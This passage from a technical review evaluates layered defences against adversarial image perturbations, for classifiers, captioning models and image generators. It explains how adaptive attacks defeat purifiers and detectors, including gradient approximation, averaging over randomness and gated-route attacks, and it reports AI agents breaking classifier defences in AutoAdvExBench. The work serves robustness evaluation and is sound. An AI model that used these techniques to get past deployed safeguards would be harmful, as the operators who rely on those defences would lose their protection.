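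CDL contributes most. Removing it lowers the average score by 0.479, while removing enlargement lowers it by only 0.046, which could be chance. CDL's benefit also depends on the exact phrase. The average score was 0.344 with "t@j noisy pattern", but −0.130, −0.163 and −0.610 with three other phrases. If the rest of the stack was the same, leaving CDL out would give −0.135, so the first of those three phrases did about as well as having no CDL and the other two did worse.

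The stack took 51 seconds to clean each picture, including loading the models, compared with 93 for GrIDPure and 675 for IMPRESS. It also changed the pictures less than the other diffusion-based purifiers did, according to a measure of visual similarity.

### The same stack under an adaptive attack

Liu and colleagues then computed a perturbation with a budget of 16/255 against the cleaning modules. The table gives the average of identity similarity and quality before and after this attack.

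| Cleaning | CDL | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeFormer and enlargement | No | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.30 |
| CodeFormer and enlargement | Yes | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| CodeFormer | No | 0.28 | −0.13 | 0.41 |
| CodeFormer | Yes | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.40 |
| Enlargement | No | 0.03 | −0.09 | 0.12 |
| Enlargement | Yes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The full stack falls by only 0.02, against 0.30 without CDL, but it starts much lower, so its lead after the attack is just 0.09. The paper concludes that the full stack is the better choice if half of the perturbations are adaptive, but by the paper's own averages it does worse in that case, at 0.09 against 0.14 without CDL. The full stack would do better only if more than about two thirds of the perturbations were adaptive.

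The full stack's average score fell only slightly under the attack because a rise in quality, from −0.03 to 0.24, nearly offset a large drop in identity similarity, from 0.23 to −0.09. The full stack therefore did not withstand the attack for someone who wants portraits of a particular person. Without CDL, identity similarity fell by less, from 0.18 to −0.06.

When CodeFormer was the only cleaning module, the fall was about 0.40 with or without CDL. The fall was much smaller with enlargement, so enlargement may be the most useful module against an informed attacker, even though it contributed least in the ordinary test. Liu and colleagues suggest choosing between CodeFormer and enlargement according to the perturbation detected, which would add a gate to the stack.

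The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Removing CDL from the full stack lowered the score from 0.385 to −0.094 in the first test, but raised it from 0.10 to 0.29 in the second, before the attack. The attack also did not target CDL itself. An attacker could include the changed training in the search and look for a perturbation that the new phrase does not absorb.

### Blur, patches and warping

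All the layers so far assume that the attacker adds a small number to each pixel value. Other changes, such as warping, can also preserve a picture's meaning. Warping moves an edge by a pixel or so, which a person may barely notice, but it can change the values along that edge by 100 levels or more. The warped picture may also resemble the natural images a generative model has learned to produce, in which case the model is unlikely to correct it.

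Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, tested classifiers under four kinds of attack: blurring, a patch covering part of the image, warping, and ordinary added perturbations. Their purifier, NAPPure, searches for the clean image x and the attack's settings p at the same time, by minimising

‖D(x + noise) − x‖² + λ₁·φ(p) + λ₂·‖x′ − f(x, p)‖².

Here x′ is the attacked image, D is a diffusion model's denoiser, and f applies the blur, patch or warp described by p. The first term is small for natural-looking images, the second penalises extreme settings, and the third penalises differences between x′ and the result of applying f to x. NAPPure starts with x equal to x′ and p set to no change, then updates x and p in turn.

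For an added perturbation, f(x, p) is x + p. If p can take any value without penalty, the third term can always be zero, leaving only the search for a natural-looking image. Nan and colleagues point out that an existing purifier based on likelihood maximisation does this. Such a purifier is therefore a special case for added perturbations.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, on pictures of traffic signs.

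| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warping | Added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 13.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| DiffPure | 61.5 | 46.3 | 21.9 | 60.7 |
| Likelihood maximisation | 53.3 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 79.1 |
| NAPPure, kind of attack known | 86.9 | 74.2 | 51.4 | 83.2 |
| NAPPure, kind of attack unknown | 76.2 | 57.2 | 37.4 | 66.4 |

Likelihood maximisation reaches 79% accuracy under added perturbations but only 9% under warping, so testing it only on added perturbations would miss this weakness. Adding DiffPure would not fix it. DiffPure failed on 78.1% of warped images and likelihood maximisation on 91.2%, so if both had faced the same images, they would have failed together on at least 0.781 + 0.912 − 1 = 69% of them. This figure is only indicative, because Nan and colleagues attacked each defence separately.

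NAPPure's best results require the operator to know which kind of attack is coming. The version that doesn't need this knowledge still assumes that the attack is one of the four kinds. On small CIFAR-10 photographs, its accuracy under warping was barely higher than DiffPure's (25.4% against 23.1%), and it did slightly worse than DiffPure on added perturbations. Its advantage was clearer against an attack on the traffic signs that combined weaker versions of all four kinds, where its accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 30.0% for DiffPure.

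These results all concern classifiers, but someone defending a captioning model or an image editor should include warped and patched pictures in the table.

### Perturbations made in other spaces

An attacker can also use an image generator to create the perturbation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) encodes a photograph into Stable Diffusion's latent space, then adjusts the latent until the decoded picture misleads a classifier. Random resizing and cropping during this search help the effect survive ordinary image processing. The attack targets classifiers rather than generative models.

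The decoder tends to produce smooth changes, so these perturbations contain much less fine detail than ordinary ones, and cleaning methods that work mainly on fine detail have difficulty removing them. When the search used the classifier ResNet-50, the attack succeeded 63.9% of the time against DiffPure, compared with 35.5% for the best of seven other attacks. Against HGD, a denoiser trained to restore a classifier's internal features, the rates were 91.3% and 77.4%.

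The size of the changes may explain part of this lead. The stated budget was 16/255, but the search penalised larger changes rather than forbidding them. Changing every value by the full 16 levels would give a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.0 dB. Shaar and colleagues report a lower average of 22.3 dB, so many pictures must have exceeded the budget. In a study with eight participants, 19% of the attacked pictures were taken for originals, compared with 91.5% of the clean ones.

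The attack could still reveal a weakness that several layers share. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder should reproduce a picture from its own decoder unusually well, so the reconstruction error may stay low. A detector based on that error, and a purifier such as UDAP that stops when the error is small, might then both let the picture through. Nobody has tested this, so an operator who combines the two should check for it.

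*Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) protects photographs from models that turn a picture into a video by perturbing the picture in two spaces. It first converts the picture to a colour format with one channel for brightness and two for colour, and perturbs only the colour channels. It then perturbs the coarse wave patterns that make up the picture. It limits the final change to each pixel to 16/255. It also optimises the perturbation to make the video model's later layers resemble an early layer that carries little meaning.

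To isolate the effect of the two spaces, they computed an ordinary pixel perturbation with the same objective. The table gives identity similarity between the photographs and videos made by CogVideoX, and lower values mean better protection. In the main test, unprotected photographs scored 0.72.

| Cleaning | Pixel perturbation | Two-space perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| JPEG | 0.57 | 0.47 |
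| DiffPure | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| GrIDPure | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| IMPRESS | 0.58 | 0.46 |

None of the cleaners restores much of the likeness under the two-space perturbation. DiffPure lowers it and gives 0.33 for both perturbations, so it probably damages the faces itself. The two-space perturbation was already stronger before cleaning, which accounts for most of its lead afterwards. Leaving DiffPure aside, the cleaners recovered 0.02 to 0.05 under the pixel perturbation and 0.00 to 0.03 under the two-space one. These differences are small, but a defender gains little from adding a second cleaner if each recovers almost nothing.

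Combining two perturbations does not always preserve the strengths of both. Chen and colleagues added HF-ADB, whose fine pattern tends to survive cleaning but protects poorly, to SimAC, which protects well until someone cleans the picture. A face detector found no face in 87% of the pictures generated from the combined version before cleaning, but found one in every picture generated after cleaning with DiffPure. The researchers suggest that SimAC's stronger perturbation masked the HF-ADB pattern.

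### One attack against eight purifiers

Layers that work in different ways may still share a weakness. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, computed perturbations with a budget of 4/255 against one purifier and tested them on eight others in front of the same ImageNet classifier. The purifier they attacked was a fast diffusion model with only three denoising steps. They averaged over five random runs at each step of the search and used no information about the other purifiers.

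The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier got wrong after cleaning. The first attack does not account for purifiers, and the last one targets a simple filter that averages neighbouring pixels.

| Purifier under test | Attack on classifier only | Attack through diffusion purifier | Attack through averaging filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise and blur | 32.8 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
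| JPEG | 19.4 | 82.2 | 35.8 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 | 7.4 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 | 44.4 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 | 9.8 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 | 13.2 |

Each attack used the same perturbed images for all eight purifiers, so the limits on joint misses apply. Under the first attack, JPEG and DiffPure both fail on at most 6.0% of images, and on about 1.2% if their failures are independent. Under the attack through the diffusion purifier, both fail on at least 82.2 + 63.6 − 100 = 45.8% of images. The two seem complementary only when the attacker does not account for purification. The experiment did not test running them in series, which could give a different result.

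Perturbations that survive a diffusion purifier usually survive simple filters too, but perturbations computed through the averaging filter rarely survive DiffPure. An operator who tests a stack only with attacks on its weakest layer could therefore wrongly conclude that the layers fail on different inputs.

To explain the overlap, Wang and colleagues added random noise to images and mapped where each purifier's output still responded to it. These sensitive places overlapped across all the purifiers, though the stronger purifiers had fewer of them. A perturbation confined to the places where a stronger purifier is sensitive therefore has a good chance of surviving the weaker ones too. The shared classifier may also contribute to the overlap, since every surviving perturbation has to mislead the same model. Qiu and colleagues found another shared weakness in OSCP and DBLP, the two latent diffusion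 purifiers that VOID defeated when they were placed in front of a classifier. They attribute this weakness to the purifiers' reliance on a stable generation process, which standard attacks do not target.

Wang and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a generative model, but with specially trained vision encoders instead of purifiers. A perturbation computed against one such encoder, FARE, made LLaVA answer 13.8% of questions wrongly when it used FARE and 11.6% when it used another, SimCLIP. Perturbations computed against the ordinary CLIP encoder had almost no effect with either. Replacing one specially trained encoder with another would therefore add little diversity. The study didn't test detectors, or attacks that carry over from one type of defence to another, so it doesn't show whether a detector would catch perturbations that the purifiers miss.

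### The missing test of all three layers

No published study appears to have combined input denoising, latent purification and a detector on one generative model and then tested the effect of removing each in turn. The stack by Liu and colleagues comes closest, but it has no detector and does not correct the generator's latent. VALD pairs detection with merging several descriptions, and LoRD pairs it with a correction inside the generator. MagNet, DDAD and DGAP protect classifiers rather than generative models.

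Three layers give eight possible combinations, including using none. An operator can run all eight on the same inputs and calculate, for each kind of perturbation, how much worse the results become when one layer is missing. The operator can remove a layer if it makes no difference to the results under the worst kind of perturbation and does not improve them on clean inputs.

Removing the denoiser can distort this comparison unless the operator also resets the latent purifier's stopping threshold. If the detector acts as a gate, removing it can mean either cleaning every input or cleaning none. The operator needs to test both, because the gated stack may do better than cleaning none but worse than cleaning every input.

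## Testing the whole defence against an attacker who knows it

Removing layers one at a time shows how much each one adds against a fixed set of perturbations. An attacker who knows the defence will compute new perturbations against it, so the final test needs an adaptive attack on all the layers together.

Testing each layer alone can make a stack look much safer than it is. A perturbation computed against the denoiser may set off the detector, and one computed to evade the detector may not survive denoising. Neither result rules out a perturbation that survives denoising and also evades the detector.

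What the attacker has to achieve depends on what happens after a flag. Let x′ be the perturbed input, s the detector's score, τ its threshold, P the cleaning and f the model. If the stack rejects flagged inputs and cleans the rest, the attacker needs

s(x′) ≤ τ and a wrong output f(P(x′)).

If the stack cleans flagged inputs and passes the others straight to the model, either of two outcomes is enough:

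s(x′) ≤ τ and a wrong output f(x′), or

s(x′) > τ and a wrong output f(P(x′)).

An attacker can pick the easier route for each input, so a gated stack needs to be tested on both routes. In DGAP's adaptive test, about two thirds of the attacked recordings got past the gate.

### What a sound test contains

Most attacks follow gradients from the model's output back to the pixels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil these gradients without becoming harder to fool. It may contain a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. It may act at random, so the gradient from a single run is misleading. Or it may chain so many steps that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

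Backward-pass approximation deals with steps that have no useful gradient. The evaluator runs the real defence to get the output, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function with similar behaviour had taken the difficult step's place. A cleaner returns something close to its input, so the simplest replacement is a function that changes nothing:

∇ₓ f(P(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at P(x).

Expectation over transformations deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random change t, the evaluator looks for a perturbation that works on average, using

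∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

In practice, this means averaging the gradients from several random runs at every step of the search.

A long chain of processing steps can hide a defence's weakness without removing it, even when every step has a gradient. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compressed images as JPEGs 50 times in a row before passing them to an ImageNet classifier. With an attack budget of 8/255, accuracy was 67.9% when the attack computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when it computed them through only one.

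Athalye's team say evaluators should suspect that an attack is too weak if a one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps, if an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, or if a very large perturbation budget still leaves some inputs correctly classified. Räber and his co-authors found such a case with Hyperprior, a learned compression model. At a budget of 8/255, a classifier given Hyperprior's output kept 78.7% accuracy when the attack used Hyperprior's true gradients, but 27.2% when the attack ignored Hyperprior. When the attack used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%.

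The evaluator also has to give the attack enough computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting the attacker to a few thousand steps is not meaningful, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. A reasonable rule is to keep adding steps until the defence's results stop getting worse.

Finally, the evaluator should run several attacks and keep the most damaging one for each input. If two attacks each leave a model with 50% accuracy, the combined accuracy is still 50% when they succeed on the same images, but zero when they succeed on opposite halves of the test set.

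### Combinations that failed

Researchers learned most of this from defences that failed, nearly all of them for classifiers. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether combining several weak defences makes a strong one. They combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 and treated an image as perturbed if any of them flagged it. The perturbations needed to fool the classifier alone had an average total length of 0.11. Those needed to evade all three detectors as well averaged 0.18 and were still invisible.

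One reason is that the detectors shared weaknesses. Perturbations computed against a detector that uses the classifier's inner layers also evaded one that uses the classifier's final layer 92% of the time, and one that uses the pixels 51% of the time. Perturbations computed against the final-layer detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time. An evaluator who attacked only the final-layer detector would have thought the three complemented each other well.

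He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, which detects perturbed images by comparing the classifier's outputs for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. On CIFAR-10, they fooled the classifier and evaded detection on every image they tried. The attacked images had an average detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for clean images, and a lower score indicates a more normal image.

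Oddly, beating the whole check took a smaller perturbation (0.60) than beating colour reduction alone (0.95). The attack on colour reduction was probably far from optimal, since rounding the colours removes the gradient and the search had to rely partly on luck. The perturbation size that an attack needs is only an upper bound on the defence's strength, because a better attack may need less.

MagNet's developers claimed protection only against an attacker who knew the classifier but not MagNet's autoencoders. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* showed that keeping the autoencoders secret helped little. Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and computed perturbations against them. These perturbations also worked on the real MagNet, for 99% of handwritten digits and 100% of CIFAR-10 images. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 length of the perturbations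 rose from 0.30 without a defence to 0.45 with MagNet, which is a change of about 2/255 per value if spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values.

The same paper shows that cleaning can move attacked images further from the originals. APE-GAN, a purifier similar to MagNet's, increased the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

PixelDefend's developers thought an attack on the complete system impractical because the gradient would have to pass through a very long chain of steps. Athalye and colleagues used backward-pass approximation instead. At a budget of 8/255, their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, whereas PixelDefend's developers had reported 46% with an ordinary classifier. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained on perturbed images made it no more robust than that training alone. The team found that seven of nine defences from one conference depended on spoiled gradients, and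 they broke six of these completely and one partly.

A standard attack is sometimes enough to break a defence if it is run on the whole system. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) reports that ordinary PGD, run through the denoiser HGD and the classifier together, reduced accuracy to 0%.

### How better gradients changed DiffPure's results

DiffPure is especially hard to test because it combines randomness with a long chain of steps. Its developers computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving an equation backwards instead of storing every step, but can introduce numerical errors. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) instead uses a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, so the evaluator can compute its gradients directly.

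The table gives the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 classifier behind DiffPure at a budget of 8/255. The defence is the same in every row.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Backward-pass approximation | 81.5% |
| PGD with the adjoint method | 74.4% |
| AutoAttack with the surrogate | 63.6% |
| PGD with the surrogate | 46.8% |

GDMP, another diffusion purifier, had 75.6% accuracy against an attack using backward-pass approximation and 24.1% against one using the surrogate. Lee and Kim recommend using PGD, averaging over random runs, and computing gradients directly through the full defence when memory allows.

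Researchers tested DiffCAP and DGAP with backward-pass approximation, the weakest kind of attack in the table. The attack's weakness may therefore partly explain why LLaVA still captioned attacked images well when DiffCAP protected it, just as it partly explains DiffPure's 81.5%.

Thorough tests of diffusion purifiers require a lot of computation. Räber and colleagues attacked a reduced version of Lee and Kim's improved purifier, using 64 ImageNet photographs that the classifier initially got right. Over the second half of a 100-step attack, the classifier still got 28.1% of them right on average. But only 14.1% stayed correct at every step, and an attacker who can submit several versions of an image would bring accuracy closer to this lower figure. Using one A100 graphics processor, they could attack only 16 images a day. A slow purifier's high accuracy may therefore partly reflect limited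 testing.

### Why realistic reconstructions are hard to attack

*Keep It Real* also offers realism as a reason why some purifiers resist attack better than others. Räber's team tested learned compression models as purifiers for ImageNet classifiers. They define realism as how closely the distribution of reconstructed images matches that of natural ones. A realistic model may replace the leaves on a tree with different ones, as long as they look plausible.

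One of their models, CRDR, has an adjustable realism setting. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, in percent, as the attack takes more steps.

| PGD steps | 4/255: low realism | 4/255: high realism | 8/255: low realism | 8/255: high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2 | 36.1 | 8.6 | 24.4 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 23.3 | 3.1 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 20.8 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 400 | 7.7 | 19.2 | 1.5 | 6.5 |

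High realism helps in every row. Part of the lead comes from better accuracy on clean images, which is 62.0% with high realism and 46.1% with low realism. But the high-realism version also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 steps at 4/255, 31% compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

Räber and his co-authors give two explanations. The first is that realistic images stay close to those the classifier was trained on, whereas compression artefacts can mislead it by themselves. The second is that invented detail covers up the perturbation.

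They argue that spoiled gradients are not the cause, since the classifier's loss varied about as irregularly under small changes to the image at both settings. But it varied about six times as much as it did for the classifier alone, so the tests probably understate the weakness of both versions. At 16/255, gradients from an imitation network did more damage than CRDR's true gradients. The accuracy figures are therefore upper limits, and even these are low at 8/255.

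Invented detail is a drawback in front of an image editor, which would return the invented leaves to the user.

A realistic cleaner does not always add to other protection either. Räber's team placed CRDR in front of 11 classifiers that already resisted perturbations well. At 4/255, accuracy under attack fell by 3.9 to 6.0 percentage points for all 11. The team suspects that compression discards features these classifiers rely on.

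### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and challenged the assumption that detecting a perturbation is easier than giving the right answer despite it. Many of the methods missed perturbed images even when the attacker did not know about the detector.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a link between the two tasks. Suppose a classifier with a detector labels a clean image x correctly and, for every image within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. It is then possible to build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every image within ε/2 of x:

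1. Run the original system on the perturbed image x′. If it does not reject x′, return its label.
2. Otherwise, find any image within ε/2 of x′ that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.

Step 2 always succeeds, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and the system never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance. The search would take far too long in practice for the classifier to be usable. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields an equally slow detector for ε.

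The theorem gives readers a way to check a detector's published results. The share of images that the system handles correctly is at least

1 − (ordinary errors + false alarms + missed attacks).

For one CIFAR-10 detector, Tramèr calculated 1 − (5% + 20% + 19%) = 56%, for perturbations with a total length of up to 4. The best classifier he knew of reached only 10% at a length of 2. Either the detector amounted to an unnoticed breakthrough in classification, or the attack used to test it was too weak. Of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known at the time.

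A detector could still work, since very slow classifiers might be more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts that they are, because the known obstacle to robustness is too little training data, and his construction uses no more data than the detector did. Defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the pattern. The best guaranteed accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier against perturbations of 4/255 and 37% for a detector against perturbations of 8/255.

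Tramèr's proofs cover classifiers, but the step from detection to correct answers should also apply to captions. That step uses only distances between inputs, so "the correct label" can be replaced with "an acceptable caption for the clean image".

The option to reject therefore roughly doubles the perturbation budget a system can withstand. A stack that cleans flagged inputs instead of rejecting them does not get this benefit, because it still has to answer every input, so it is fairer to compare it with the best robust model at the full budget.

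### Can evasion and survival conflict?

The best argument for layers is that they place conflicting demands on the attacker. A perturbed input must look typical to evade the detector, but it must also push the purifier's output far from the truth to mislead the model. If few perturbations within the budget do both, two weak layers could make a strong defence. The argument is strongest when the system rejects flagged inputs, because if it only cleans them, the attacker can choose between evading the detector and getting past the cleaning.

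DSVDD-AE puts the idea to the test. Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, trained an autoencoder to place the latents of each CIFAR-10 class near a fixed centre. The detection score is

s(x) = minₖ ‖z − cₖ‖² + 0.1·‖x − x̂‖²,

where z is the latent, cₖ the centre for class k and x̂ the reconstruction. The classifier then receives the reconstruction.

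The team counts an attacked image as defended if the detector flags it or the classifier labels it correctly. These are the results for their better version at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Test | Flagged | Not flagged, correct | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 9.2% | 79.5% | – |
| Attack on the classifier only | 11.1% | 68.3% | 79.3% |
| Attack through purifier and classifier | 30.1% | 0.2% | 30.3% |
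| Attack that also lowers the detection score | 16.0% | 38.4% | 54.4% |

When the attacker accounts for the purifier, the purifier gives almost no protection, and nearly all of the protection comes from the detector. Defense-VAE, a purifying autoencoder without a detector, defended only 0.7% of images under such an attack, so the detector helps. But it also flags 9.2% of clean images. With a threshold that flags about 1% of them, the share of images defended falls to 20.1%.

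The last row does show a conflict, since lowering the detection score weakened the attack on the classifier. Matsumura and colleagues conclude that the detector restricts the attacker even when the attacker evades it. However, the attacker does not have to accept this trade-off. An attack that ignored the detector already succeeded on about 70% of images, and the team found no weighting of the two goals that did more damage. An attacker could also keep those successes and try other weightings only on the images that the detector caught. The true figure under a fully adaptive attack is therefore at most 30.3%, and the 54.4% mainly reflects the weaker attack.

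A better single layer, AdMVAE, also beat the combination. This purifier rebuilds images from stored features of clean ones. Without any detector, it defended 37.7%, with 86.3% accuracy on clean images. The defence rates are uncertain because the attack took only 20 steps and the paper mentions no averaging over random runs, although AdMVAE and the better version of DSVDD-AE both use randomness. A version of DSVDD-AE without randomness defended only 11.9%. Matsumura's team suggest that randomness disrupts the attacker's gradients, which is the effect that averaging is meant to remove.

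Other combinations gave similar results. MagNet and the three detectors He's team tested forced attackers to use perturbations 50% to 60% larger, so the conflict was real but far too small to stop them.

### Perturbations designed to survive cleaning

For generative models, the closest work to adaptive attacks comes from people who design protective perturbations. *StyleGuard*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), protects paintings with a perturbation budget of 8/255. It searches for a perturbation with three aims. The first is to raise the training loss of several versions of Stable Diffusion, as Anti-DreamBooth does for a single version. The second is to shift the mean and variance of the picture's encoded features, which carry much of its style, towards those of a painting in another style. The third is to raise the noise-prediction error of several diffusion purifiers and upscalers, so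 that they strengthen the perturbation instead of removing it.

The team cleaned protected paintings and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them with DreamBooth. Noise Upscaling adds noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model to remove it while enlarging the picture. The table gives precision, here roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble those from a model trained on clean paintings. Lower values mean better protection.

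| Protection | No cleaning | DiffPure | Noise Upscaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Glaze | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Mist | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| MetaCloak | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| StyleGuard | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The cleaners in this test used different models from those in StyleGuard's search, so a trainer cannot count on escaping StyleGuard's protection just by switching to another diffusion model. The part of the search aimed at cleaners may matter less than its designers suggest, because precision without it was already far below that of every earlier method, at 0.06 after DiffPure and 0.10 after Noise Upscaling.

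Li, Zhang and colleagues report, however, that StyleGuard is less effective against commercial upscalers and against LoRA fine-tuning on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where precision was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for clean paintings. They did not test it against UDAP or EditorClean. Yang and colleagues also found denoisers hard to disrupt with their own purification-resistant protection.

Someone who attacks a captioning service can study its defence before computing the perturbation, so a fair test of that defence needs an adaptive attacker. An artist who protects a picture with a perturbation has to publish it first, and a trainer can choose a cleaner years later, so a fair test of the protection needs an adaptive cleaner.

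StyleGuard is still relevant to cleaning stacks because it shows, like Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack on their own stack, that one perturbation can withstand more than one cleaner. An attacker targeting a captioning model could try to do the same.

### How much of the work a machine can do

Adaptive tests take skilled labour, which is one reason so many papers lack them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models could do this work by themselves. They gave AI agents the code of 75 classifier defences, of which 24 were tidy versions written as exercises for students and 51 were implementations from research. A defence counted as broken if an attack reduced its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images.

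Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but no more than 9 of the 51 research implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 exercises and 11 research implementations. The researchers split each attack into four stages and recorded how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the research implementations.

| Stage completed | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defence in the required form | 31 |
| Obtain gradients | 22 |
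| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the first stage, before the agent had tested the defence. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. Untidy or outdated code protected these defences, but that protection will not last.

These results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so they underestimate what an attacker can automate now. Model fees ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so an operator can afford to have an agent attack a stack before release. If the agent fails, the operator should find out at which stage, because Carlini and colleagues show that many failures are unrelated to the defence.

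### A checklist for published claims

1. **Which model?** Check whether the result comes from a classifier or a generative model, and whether the researchers scored the final caption, edit or portrait.
2. **What counts as success?** If a flag counts as a successful defence, look up the false alarm rate. A detector that flags 9% of everything at random would "defend" 9% of attacked inputs.
3. **Which attacks?** Look for an attack that covers every layer, including the gate and its threshold. It should average over randomness and use gradients from the real defence or a close imitation. If the only adaptive attack treats cleaning as if it changed nothing, expect the true result to be worse.
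4. **Did the attack work properly?** Results should stop getting worse as the number of steps grows, and a very large budget should defeat the defence. If an attack with less information does more damage, the stronger-looking one is faulty.
5. **Which layers did the researchers remove?** They should compute a new attack for each reduced version, because a perturbation made for the full stack may be a poor attack on a part of it. Compare the stack with its best single layer, and with the best single layer from other work.
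6. **What happened to clean outputs?** Look for results on unperturbed inputs of the kind the system will receive, including small print, faces and compressed photographs. The time per input belongs here too.
7. **Is a detector's result plausible?** Add up ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks, subtract the sum from 100%, and compare the result with the best robust classifier at half the budget. If the detector is far ahead, wait for someone else to attack it.
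8. **Who moved last?** For a defence against attackers, the attack should come after the defence is complete. For a protective perturbation, the cleaner should come after the perturbation.
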